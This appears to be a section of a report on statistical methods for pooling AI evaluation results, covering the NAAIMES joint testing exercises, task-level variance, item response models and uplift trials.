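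### What reporting formats and guidance would fix

Every Eval Ever, the shared database described by IBM Research, stores each result in a standard record with fields for who ran the test, how they accessed the model, the generation settings, the standard error, and whether a high score is good or bad. This would save analysts a lot of work and reveal many mismatches. For example, it might keep them from averaging a success rate with a failure rate.

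However, contributors can leave most of the fields blank, and often do. Averaged across the 31 reporting formats in the database, only 30% of records give the number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate, and 23% give the maximum number of tokens. The hosting platform is missing from 98% of all results. The database also keeps repeated runs as separate records, so analysts must identify duplicates themselves to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

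Two evaluations can differ in ways that even a complete record doesn't show. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 public tests and compared the scores with the official ones, question by question. On one test, the same procedure had selected entirely different questions because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. On another, the official outputs for one model were blank and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers. The shared format revealed these discrepancies, but not always their causes.

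Two guidance documents deal more directly with how people run the tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, introduced the January 2026 draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The July 2026 NAAIMES guide builds on that draft and adds advice for outside evaluators, especially on elicitation. If developers followed both, a pooled analysis of their scores on shared, automatically graded tests would be much easier to defend.

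Most safety results fall outside that category. The NAAIMES guide excludes tests of safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, studies of how much AI helps people, most of the special problems of testing agents, and the interpretation of results. OpenAI's jailbreak and scheming tests would therefore be out of scope. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network will next work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

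Developers may also agree on procedures among themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026) reports that the body would support outside testing before release and accredit auditors, but that its founders had not decided whether it should run tests itself. The founders did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations. A pooled mean from that round would describe the founders' models and perhaps a few others.

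## What happened when several government institutes tested the same model?

In a 2024 pilot, three government institutes ran the same tests on the same model and got scores up to 9 percentage points apart, although sampling error was below one point. On a maths test, most of the gap came from a fault in how one institute ran the test. On a reading test, it came from prompts that the institutes had deliberately written differently. A random-effects model would have counted both as heterogeneity, and someone who saw only the scores could not have told them apart.

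### A fault in a maths test

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed NAAIMES, organised a pilot before its first meeting in November 2024. The US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and their technical staff met weekly to compare methods. The scores are now only of historical interest. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot as a proof of concept. The network's members knew that at least two of the three tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but they wanted to learn about joint testing.

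GSM8K is a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step before answering. The US and Singapore institutes used the same eight examples.

| Institute | First score | Score after joint debugging | Published uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | none given |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | ±0.6 |
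| US | 96.4% | 96.4% | ±0.5 |

The institutes then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to output parsing and token limits. In output parsing, a program finds the final answer in the model's response. A program that expects "1200" may mark a correct answer wrong if the model writes "$1,200". A low token limit can cut off the model's reasoning before it reaches an answer. Fixing these problems raised Singapore's score by 6.3 percentage points, or about 83 of the test's 1,319 questions.

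The correction reduced the standard deviation across the three institutes from 3.4 points to 0.9, a 93% drop in variance. With equal weights, which are close to what a random-effects model would use here, the Hartung-Knapp interval for the mean shrank from 85–102% to 94–98%.

An analyst with only the first three scores would have known that something was wrong, because I-squared was about 95%, but not which institute was at fault. The pattern would have looked the same if the UK and US programs had been accepting wrong answers. The documented settings would have been little help, since the two institutes that used the same worked examples had the scores that were furthest apart. With per-question results, the analyst could have listed the questions that only Singapore marked wrong, but someone would still have had to read the responses to find out why.

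The network's members now broadly agree that evaluators should carry out quality checks, such as reading transcripts, even when resources are limited, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026.

#### Is the remaining gap real?

After the correction, the US and Singapore were only 0.2 points apart, and the UK was 1.4 points below Singapore. The UK had used different worked examples, which may explain its lower score, but one institute's result isn't enough to establish that.

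The published uncertainties match the usual standard error for 1,319 questions. By that formula, the 1.6-point gap between the UK and the US is about two standard errors, so it could only just be chance. But the formula assumes each institute drew its own questions. If they all used the same ones, an unusually easy or hard set would have raised or lowered all the scores together, and the gap is stronger evidence of a real difference than the formula implies.

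Suppose the model got 69 questions wrong in the UK run and 48 in the US run, which fits the published scores, and that 30 of these questions were wrong in both. The results would then differ on only 57 questions. The standard error of the gap between the scores would be about 0.6 points instead of 0.8, making the gap 2.8 standard errors. An analyst needs per-question results to make this calculation.

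Joint debugging can also make institutes' results more similar. People look hardest for faults when a score differs from the others, and they may stop looking once it matches. The 0.9 points may therefore understate how much careful institutes would differ if they worked alone. NAAIMES now advises evaluators to check early results against developers' published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to catch a badly configured model, but it could make results more similar in the same way.

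### A choice in a reading test

SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, so a model that makes up answers loses points. The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. This time the institutes deliberately wrote their prompts differently to see how much the differences mattered.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
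|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Prescriptive | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The standard deviation is 4.7 points, larger than on GSM8K before the correction, but this spread did not come from an error. The US institute had spent extra time improving its prompts, so its score measures what the model could do with that help, whereas the other two scores came from basic instructions.

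The mean of the three results is 77.8, with a Hartung-Knapp interval of about 66 to 90, but few people need an average over whatever prompts the institutes chose. The US result is more useful for judging the model's full abilities, and the other two are more useful for judging casual use. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes found it more informative to report a range of scores across prompting strategies.

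Meta-regression cannot establish why the three scores differ. The UK and Singapore differed in whether they gave worked examples, and their scores were 4.2 points apart. The UK and US scores were 9.4 points apart, but those institutes differed in both reasoning and instructions, so the two effects can't be separated. A regression on worked examples and reasoning would fit the three scores perfectly, leaving no residual variation from which to estimate tau.

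A single institute could have answered the question better by running all eight combinations of the three choices on the same questions. It generally makes sense to study a deliberate choice within one site, where everything else stays the same. The pilot's participants discussed registering their experiments beforehand, but that wouldn't necessarily have prevented the GSM8K fault, because the fault wasn't a deliberate choice.

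### Why three results can't predict a fourth

Suppose a fourth institute plans to run SQuAD2.0 on the same model. The standard error of the mean is 4.7/√3, or 2.7 points, so the prediction interval is

77.8 ± t × √(4.7² + 2.7²) = 77.8 ± t × 5.4.

With three sites, the prediction interval formula from Higgins and colleagues uses a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, where t is 12.7. The interval runs from 9 to 147, although the scale's maximum is 100. Calculating on the log-odds scale keeps the interval within bounds, but it still runs from about 6 to 99.5.

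Other multipliers give narrower intervals. With two degrees of freedom, t is 4.3 and the interval is 54 to 101. The normal-distribution value of 1.96 gives 67 to 88, which looks reasonable but treats the spread as known. Three results are too few to estimate the spread precisely. If the institutes' true scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for tau is about 2.5 to 30 points.

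The fourth institute's test plans would be a much better guide to its score than any of these intervals. If it intends to use step-by-step reasoning and carefully improved instructions, a score near 83 is more likely than one near 73. But anyone who knows those plans can no longer treat the institutes as exchangeable.

### The second and third exercises

Further joint exercises could have provided more estimates to pool, but the network mostly divided the work instead of repeating it. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the second exercise, which tested the safeguards of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests, and the other institutes helped translate the prompts and judged the responses. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, with slightly different hardware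 or software, but the main results come from a single run per language.

The institutes therefore differed mainly in how they judged responses, and even this can change what a test measures. Canadian reviewers judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law, under which T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright since 2016, so a prompt meant to test whether the models would help infringe copyright no longer involved anything illegal. Different institutes also judged different languages, so a lower score in one language could partly reflect stricter reviewers. Vij and colleagues attributed over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the responses, leaving less than 20% that differences between reviewers could explain.

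*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, whose results the network first published in July 2025. One part tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Singapore again ran the main tests, but the chapters by Canada, France and Korea gave different overall pass rates for the same agent in English, at 57.1%, about 60% and 59.5% respectively. The institutes may have differed in how they treated runs that nobody could score.

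#### Three institutes test hacking ability

The cybersecurity part was closer to a multi-site study. The UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, called E and F, on the Cybench hacking exercises and 79 easier ones from Intercode. They agreed on a baseline of 10 attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a temperature of 0.7. Each institute then varied different settings.

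Seah and colleagues analysed the results with HiBayES, a hierarchical modelling tool from the UK institute, and found that the choice of benchmark mattered most. In one set of runs, at a temperature of 1.0, the average success rates were:

| Model | Cybench | Intercode |
|---|---|---|
| E | 10.5% | 67.5% |
| F | 8.2% | 56.5% |

If one institute had tested Model E only on Cybench and another only on Intercode, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 40 points, even if they had tested in the same way. The models differed by only 2 points on Cybench and 11 on Intercode.

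Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. The UK institute's later test, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, suggests that this last result may not apply to stronger models.

Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's success rate showed no clear effect. Model F ran with two other settings that stopped it from choosing unlikely tokens, which may have limited the effect of temperature. Two institutes could therefore use the same temperature and still run a model quite differently if their other settings differ.

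The detailed results in Seah and colleagues clearly link the decline to Model E, but the closing summary swaps the two models and attributes it to Model F. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter account of the same work, repeats the swap. An analyst who relied on either summary would have assigned the effect to the wrong model.

Seah and colleagues break the results down by model, benchmark and setting, but not by institute, so readers can't use them to estimate how much the three institutes differed under the common baseline. This also makes the effects of the settings harder to interpret. If one institute ran all the high-temperature tests, for example, some of the apparent effect of temperature could come from that institute's computers or software. Publishing baseline results for each institute would help rule this out.

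Using the same tasks can also introduce the same error into every institute's results. One Intercode task told agents to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py". This caused one agent to fail 4 of its 10 attempts. Any institute that used the task unchanged would have had the same problem, so their scores could agree closely and all be too low. Tau measures only how much results differ between institutes, so it can't detect an error they all share.

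### Korea and Singapore build the same test twice

No fourth network-wide exercise seems to have appeared as of December 2026. But Korea and Singapore have since run a joint test that is more useful for studying differences between institutes, because each built its own version of the test and they published separate results. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AISI, 2026) announced the work in January, and *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) gave the full results in June.

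Three agents each attempted 12 office and customer service tasks ten times at each institute. In one task, an agent had to send a summary of a meeting to an outside company without revealing that its employer was considering suing that company. The institutes used the same agents, tasks, scoring criteria and judge model, but wrote their own software. In Singapore's version the agent talked directly with a simulated user, while in Korea's it had to call the user through a tool. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps, and Korea after 150 messages.

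The table shows how many runs met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

| Tasks designed by | Agent | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 10 of 60 (17%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
| Singapore | B | 35 of 60 (58%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| Singapore | C | 14 of 60 (23%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| Korea | A | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Korea | B | 20 of 55 (36%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
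| Korea | C | 10 of 52 (19%) | 11 of 60 (18%) |

In five of the six pairs, the two results are within 5 points of each other, well within sampling error. This agreement is encouraging because the test is complicated and its two versions were built independently.

The totals in Singapore's column are sometimes below 60 because the analysis left out runs that hit the limit. Singapore's version had 17 such runs and Korea's had none. If those runs count as failures, Singapore's rates on the Korean tasks become 20%, 33% and 17%, all within 2 points of Korea's. An analyst can make this adjustment only because Baek and colleagues published counts as well as percentages.

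The exception is Agent B on Singapore's tasks, where the gap is 23 points. Chance would produce a gap that large about 1% of the time in a single comparison, and about 6% of the time in at least one of six comparisons. The gap comes entirely from correctness, since B met every safety criterion in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of Korea's.

The scoring rule probably made this gap look bigger. B met 91% of the correctness criteria in Singapore's runs and 86% in Korea's, a difference of about 6 points. But each run had about five criteria, and B had to meet all of them. If B met each one independently, it would get everything right in about 61% of Singapore's runs and 44% of Korea's, a difference of 17 points. The size of the gap between two sites therefore depends on whether they report the share of criteria met or the share of perfect runs.

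The institutes also ranked the agents differently. On the Korean tasks, B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's runs (94%), followed by C (90%) and A (86%). In Korea's runs, A came first with 90%, followed by B with 84% and C with 74%. The excluded runs don't explain why the top agent differed, because even if they had met no criteria, B would still have led in Singapore's results, with about 86% to A's 81%.

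## How should differences between tasks enter the analysis?

In the data leakage test that Korea and Singapore both built, each institute ran every agent 120 times, but on only 12 tasks. The runs show fairly precisely how the agents handled those tasks. They are much weaker evidence about office and customer service work in general, because an agent might always succeed or always fail on a thirteenth task.

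### These questions, or questions like them?

The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions the test could have included, of which the actual ones are a sample.

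Suppose a model always answers the same 100 of 200 questions correctly and the other 100 incorrectly. It scores 50% every time, so its benchmark accuracy is known exactly. But another 200 questions of the same kind might have included 93 or 107 that it could answer. The standard error for generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on all questions of that kind, is 0.5/√200, or 3.5 percentage points.

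Evaluators often use this second formula without saying whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains that the formula is valid for generalized accuracy but gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

A regulator will usually care about generalized accuracy, since attackers don't limit themselves to the tasks in a test. Benchmark accuracy is enough for checking whether a new version of a model does better than the old one on the same tasks.

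Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model for estimating generalized accuracy. In its simplest form, the probability p that model i answers question j correctly follows

ln(p/(1 − p)) = θᵢ + bⱼ, with bⱼ ~ N(0, σ²).

The left side is the log-odds of success, θᵢ is the language model's capability, and bⱼ is how easy the question is. The statistical model is "mixed" because it estimates each capability as a separate fixed number but treats the questions as random draws, much as a random-effects meta-analysis treats sites. The NIST team tried the approach on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower intervals. But the approach requires more assumptions about the questions, and the analyst can check only some of them against the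 data.

The fitted difficulties also show that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Developers therefore probably can't make their private task sets comparable by asking experts to label each task as easy or hard.

#### Variation within and between questions

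A single attempt at a randomly chosen question succeeds with probability μ, so its outcome has variance μ(1 − μ). This variance has two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = Var(pⱼ) + average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

Results vary between questions because some are easier than others. They also vary within a question, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

The average score on a task determines the total variance, but not how much of it comes from differences between questions and how much from differences between attempts at the same question. NIST gives the example of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which a set of models scored about 83%, which makes the total variance 0.14 for both. One task has questions about simple tables of data, and the other has questions about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent across attempts at each table question, but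 their scores varied more from one table question to another. Repeating the attempts would therefore improve an estimate more for the logic task than for the table task, where new questions are more useful.

### Repeated runs are not new tasks

If an evaluator runs M tasks N times each, the variance of the average success rate as an estimate of generalized accuracy is

Var(pⱼ)/M + average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/(NM).

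Only the second term shrinks with more runs. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) drew success probabilities for 20 tasks evenly from between 0 and 1, then simulated repeated attempts at each. With 20 attempts per task, the average success rate was 48%. Its correct standard error was 0.073, but treating all 400 attempts as independent gave 0.025, about a third of that.

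The naive figure is also wrong for benchmark accuracy. If only those 20 tasks matter, the standard error is 0.020, because the evaluator can ignore the differences between them.

Unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would reduce the correct standard error only from 0.073 to about 0.071. Spreading the same 400 attempts over 40 tasks, with ten attempts each, would reduce it to about 0.054. This assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the population of interest. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

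The same reasoning applies when tasks are grouped into broader settings. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on about 100 tasks in each of five business settings, such as retail and banking support. The improvement ranged from 4 percentage points in retail to 14.5 in banking support and averaged 9.0. If the published standard errors are correct, the average for these five settings is uncertain by about 0.5 points. As an estimate for business settings in general, it is uncertain by about 1.7 points, because the settings differ so much and there are only five of them.

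### Sites that share tasks are not independent

Now suppose that K developers each test their own model on the same M tasks. The true success rate of site k's model on task j is

pₖⱼ = μ + aₖ + bⱼ + cₖⱼ.

Here μ is the overall average, aₖ is how far site k's model is above or below it, and bⱼ is how much easier or harder task j is than average. The last term, cₖⱼ, is the interaction between site and task, which is positive if, for example, site k's training covered that kind of task especially well. Statisticians call the site and task effects crossed because every site runs every task. If each site had its own tasks, the tasks would be nested within sites.

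The average over all sites and tasks contains K separate values of aₖ and KM separate values of cₖⱼ. But it contains only M values of bⱼ, however many sites take part, because every site used the same tasks. Leaving aside run-to-run noise, the variance of the average is therefore

σ²(task)/M + σ²(site)/K + σ²(interaction)/(KM).

In an invented example, the standard deviations are 0.30 for tasks, 0.05 for sites and 0.15 for the interaction. The task standard deviation is slightly larger than it would be if the tasks' success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With five developers and 40 tasks, the three variance terms are 0.00225, 0.0005 and 0.00011, and the standard error is 0.054. Adding developers cannot bring the standard error below 0.30/√40, or 0.047. With 50 developers it would be 0.048, while doubling the number of tasks to 80 with the original five developers would give 0.041.

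If each developer drew its own 40 tasks from the same population, the first term would be 0.30²/200 instead of 0.30²/40, and the standard error would fall to 0.033. But the developers would be much harder to compare, because one might have drawn easier tasks than another.

| Design for five developers | Different tasks in total | Standard error of the average | Standard error of the difference between two developers |
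|---|---|---|---|
| All use the same 40 tasks | 40 | 0.054 | 0.034 |
| 20 tasks in common, 20 of their own | 120 | 0.044 | 0.047, using only the common tasks |
| All use their own 40 tasks | 200 | 0.033 | 0.075 |

Shared tasks make comparisons more precise because their difficulty cancels out, as with the UK and US scores on GSM8K. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for these paired standard errors, which are smaller than unpaired ones when two models tend to succeed on the same questions. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) reports that if two scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their difference is about 70% of what it would be if they were independent.

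A common set of tasks is better for a regulator who mainly wants to know how much developers differ. It is also usually safer for estimating the industry average. Separate tasks might estimate that average better if they were chosen at random, but developers rarely choose their own tasks that way.

#### What an ordinary meta-analysis would get wrong

In the invented example with 40 shared tasks, each developer would report a standard error of about 0.053 for its model's generalized accuracy. An ordinary random-effects analysis would treat the errors in the five scores as independent, but an unusually hard set of tasks would lower all five scores together without widening the gaps between them.

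The scores would typically have a standard deviation of about 0.055, barely more than the reported standard errors alone would produce. The analysis would then estimate tau as 0.016 instead of 0.05, and the standard error of the mean as 0.025 instead of 0.054. The Hartung-Knapp correction wouldn't fix this, because it also estimates uncertainty from how much the sites disagree.

Developers that share tasks could avoid this by reporting standard errors for benchmark accuracy, which reflect only run-to-run noise. The ordinary analysis would then estimate the average success rate on those 40 tasks with a standard error of about 0.025, and it would estimate tau at 0.055, close to the true value. To generalize beyond the 40 tasks, the analyst would add the task variance, 0.00225, once at the end, which would bring the standard error back to 0.054.

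Researchers face a more extreme version of this problem when many teams analyse one dataset to see how much their choices matter. In *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis for Many-Analysts and Multiverse Studies*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) note that a standard meta-analysis would count the same data once for every team. If each team's estimate has a standard error of 0.15 and tau is 0.10, the standard formula gives a standard error of 0.018 for the mean of 100 teams. Yet the 100 teams have no more data than one team had. The correct formula when every team has the same standard error s is

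√(s² + τ²/K),

which gives 0.150. More teams can average out differences between analyses, but not the sampling error in the data they share. Bartoš and colleagues achieve this by giving each of K estimates a weight of 1/K in the likelihood, so that the data count at most once.

The problem is milder when developers share tasks, because each tests a different model and so adds some new information. The single-dataset formula gives 0.058 for the five invented developers, slightly more than the correct 0.054, because it treats the interaction as shared too. Using this formula is a reasonable conservative choice for an analyst who knows that everyone used the same tasks but has no per-task results.

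Results can also be dependent because they come from the same study. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) collected results for 516 configurations of multi-agent systems from only nine studies. In a multilevel analysis, which can allow for such grouping, these systems did slightly worse than single agents that drew several samples or had a matched budget. The difference was −0.195 on the log-odds scale, or about 18% lower odds of a correct answer. Treating the configurations as 516 independent studies would have greatly exaggerated the amount of evidence.

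### When more tasks stop helping

More tasks don't solve every problem either. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,859 agent runs, nearly all from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 54 models and 13 scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools and carrying out its commands. The researchers counted one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. They split the variation in success into effects of models, tasks, scaffolds, benchmarks and the interactions between them.

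They then calculated the reliability of the rankings. For one benchmark with M tasks and S scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

V(model)/(V(model) + V(model × task)/M + V(model × scaffold)/S + V(rest)/(MS)),

where each V is a variance on the log-odds scale. Reliability is 1 if the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models, and 0 if it reflects none. Task difficulty doesn't appear in the formula, because a hard task lowers every model's score and leaves the order unchanged.

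As the number of tasks, M, grows, the terms divided by M vanish, but the interaction between model and scaffold remains. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test with 300 tasks, reliability was 0.148, and infinitely many similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. At that limit, advantages that depend on the scaffold contribute about five and a half times as much variance as lasting differences between models. Across the nine benchmarks, infinitely many tasks would have improved reliability by at most 0.10.

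Rankings of complete systems (a model together with its scaffold) were much more reliable than rankings of models alone, with reliability of 0.935 to 0.994 compared with 0.148 to 0.841. If each AI developer tests its model in its own scaffold, a pooled analysis can therefore describe how much the systems differ, but it can't attribute the differences to the models. It would help more if every developer also ran at least part of the test in a common scaffold than if they all ran extra tasks.

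Hardy and colleagues also found that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the projected reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. As a check, they compared their model estimates with rankings on four outside benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of the leaderboard scores. This improvement is encouraging, but its size is uncertain because each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models.

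These results concern rankings. For actual scores, task difficulty no longer cancels out, and reliability was substantially lower on every benchmark. This matters for safety thresholds, because a developer that promises extra safeguards once its model solves half of a set of hacking tasks needs a reliable score, not just a reliable rank.

### What per-task counts are enough for

Most of these analyses don't require transcripts. As with a single success rate, an analyst needs only the numbers of successes and attempts at each task, provided the attempts are independent and the task's success rate stays constant. A binomial mixed model multiplies the likelihoods for all the tasks and sites and averages over the possible values of the task and site effects, so someone with the counts can fit the same model as someone with every transcript.

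Five developers who each ran 40 tasks would share 200 pairs of numbers in total. They would have to agree on a code number for each task, because otherwise nobody could separate task effects from interactions. They would also need to run each task several times. Hardy and colleagues could not separate the interaction of task, model and scaffold from chance variation, because the leaderboard data rarely included repeated runs of the same combination.

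HiBayES, the UK institute's tool that three institutes used in their joint hacking test, works with counts of this kind. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the tool on three problems. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging over all the answers gives 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES estimates overall performance as midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to span both. An analyst combining results from developers that ran very different numbers of tasks would also have to choose how much weight to give each developer.

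Another demonstration compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks, nested within their domains. The hierarchical model found the same clear differences as ordinary t-tests, but it also estimated the size and uncertainty of the differences in a single analysis.

The most relevant demonstration for safety testing used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general-purpose agents. Four models attempted the tasks, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, with ten repeats per task. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. An ordinary binomial model fitted these data poorly. A beta-binomial model, which draws a separate success probability for each task from a flexible distribution, predicted them better, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for agent evaluations. It needs only the counts. Longjohn and colleagues describe a similar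 model for image benchmarks that needs only the number of correct answers and questions in each task.

The settings in these examples may not suit a pooled analysis of developers. When Luettgau and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Claude, their prior for the spread between models had a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, only about 2.5 percentage points around a 50% success rate. Thousands of answers can override such a prior for the models tested, but with five developers it could make the industry look more uniform than it is.

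Counts are not sufficient when the success rate changes during the test. If an agent succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts, it may have had an even chance each time, or a broken tool may have caused the first five to fail before someone repaired it. Developers could address some of these cases by reporting separate counts for each day or batch of runs. The model does not use transcripts as an input, but they are still necessary for checking whether the successes and failures were genuine, as with the hacking agents that refused key steps.

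#### What one overall estimate leaves out

If each developer shares only an overall success rate and one standard error, an analyst can't tell how much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and how much from run-to-run noise, or calculate how strongly the developers' errors are correlated. The analyst can still apply the cautious single-dataset formula to the average if the developers are known to have used the same tasks. But without per-task results, the analyst can't estimate how much pairing would reduce the standard error of a difference between developers. In the invented example, pairing reduces it from 0.075 to 0.034.

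Overall scores also don't show whether two developers' models fail on the same tasks, but per-task counts do. Suppose two models each succeed at 20 of 40 hacking tasks. An attacker with access to both can complete 20 tasks if the models solve the same ones, but all 40 if they have no solved tasks in common.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows that whole benchmarks can be linked using only average scores, which lets an analyst include many tests without published question-level results. The drawback is that the answer depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks, which is arbitrary. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty in effect doubles the weight of its questions, although no underlying result has changed.

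### Linking developers that share only some tasks

Developers may agree to run a small common set of tasks while keeping the rest of their tests private. Item response models, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, can place such results on one scale. The common two-parameter version gives the probability that a model with ability θ succeeds on task j as

1/(1 + e^(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ))).

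Here bⱼ is the difficulty, the ability at which a model has an even chance of success. The discrimination, aⱼ, determines how sharply that chance rises with ability. The NIST model is close to the Rasch model, the special case in which every task has the same discrimination.

Suppose developer A's and developer B's models each succeed on 60% of the common tasks, but A's model succeeds on 80% of A's private tasks and B's model on 40% of B's. If half of each developer's tasks are common, the overall scores are 70% and 50%. But because the two models did equally well on the common tasks, an item response model would estimate that they have the same ability and that B's private tasks are harder than A's. It would predict that A's model would also score about 40% on B's private tasks.

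This calculation is impossible if there are no common tasks. Making B's model more able and B's tasks harder by the same amount leaves every predicted score unchanged, so no amount of data could distinguish a more able model on harder tasks from a less able model on easier ones. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) reviews methods for finding test questions that work differently for different groups. It shows how an anchor, a question assumed to work the same way for everyone, can resolve this ambiguity.

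A bad anchor distorts the whole scale. If B had trained its model on the common tasks and raised the model's score on them from 60% to 75%, the analysis would overestimate both that model's ability and the difficulty of B's private tasks. The predicted score for A's model on those private tasks would drop from 40% to 25%. Using several common tasks, kept secret until the test, would be much safer than using one or two public ones.

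Item response models also need a reasonably coherent ability to measure. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted them to eight safety benchmarks with 192 models and 5,067 usable questions. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance between models. Three factors explained 77%:

- how strictly a model refuses requests
- how truthful it is
- how it handles harm that depends on context

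Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.77. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated.

A single pooled safety score would combine behaviours that partly work against each other. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats safety benchmarks as measures of different kinds of harm, not of one underlying competence. Spreading a test over many benchmarks helped Hardy and colleagues rank agents by general capability, but for safety results it makes more sense to link and pool each behaviour separately.

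The Rasch model would make sharing very simple. As the textbook *AI Measurement Science* explains, an AI model's total score is sufficient for estimating its ability under the Rasch model, so once the task difficulties are known, it doesn't matter which tasks the AI model solved, only how many. But the Rasch model assumes that all tasks discriminate equally well between stronger and weaker AI models, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this assumption and rejected it on all eight benchmarks. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, so success on some questions was much stronger evidence of ability than success on others. Developers would need to share per-task results to preserve that information.

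Estimating the difficulty and discrimination of each task takes many models. Even with 192, the estimates were unstable without extra statistical constraints. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves, the 25 AdvBench questions that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Constraining the estimates with priors raised this to 68%. Five developers testing one model each could not calibrate a set of tasks by themselves, but a government institute could do it in advance by running the common tasks on many open models. A calibrated test can then be short. On several of the benchmarks, about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's previous answers, were enough to recover the full score.

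## Can trials of AI assistance from different developers be pooled?

Trials of AI assistance from different developers can in principle be pooled, and they suit meta-analysis better than any other kind of AI evaluation. They measure uplift, which is how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task compared with a control group. But the trials published so far rarely report the same kind of effect. Only two have reported how often novices succeed in a real laboratory. The evaluation organisation METR has published three comparable estimates of how AI affects programmers' working time. They average out to almost exactly no effect, but that average mixes AI tools from different periods.

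### Why uplift trials suit the method

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people or tasks to work with or without AI. The difference in results between the groups estimates the AI's effect, and the size of the groups determines the standard error. Each trial therefore provides both inputs for a random-effects model, as in the invented five-trial example. As with the ratios for safeguards, two trials can have the same effect even if one set a harder task.

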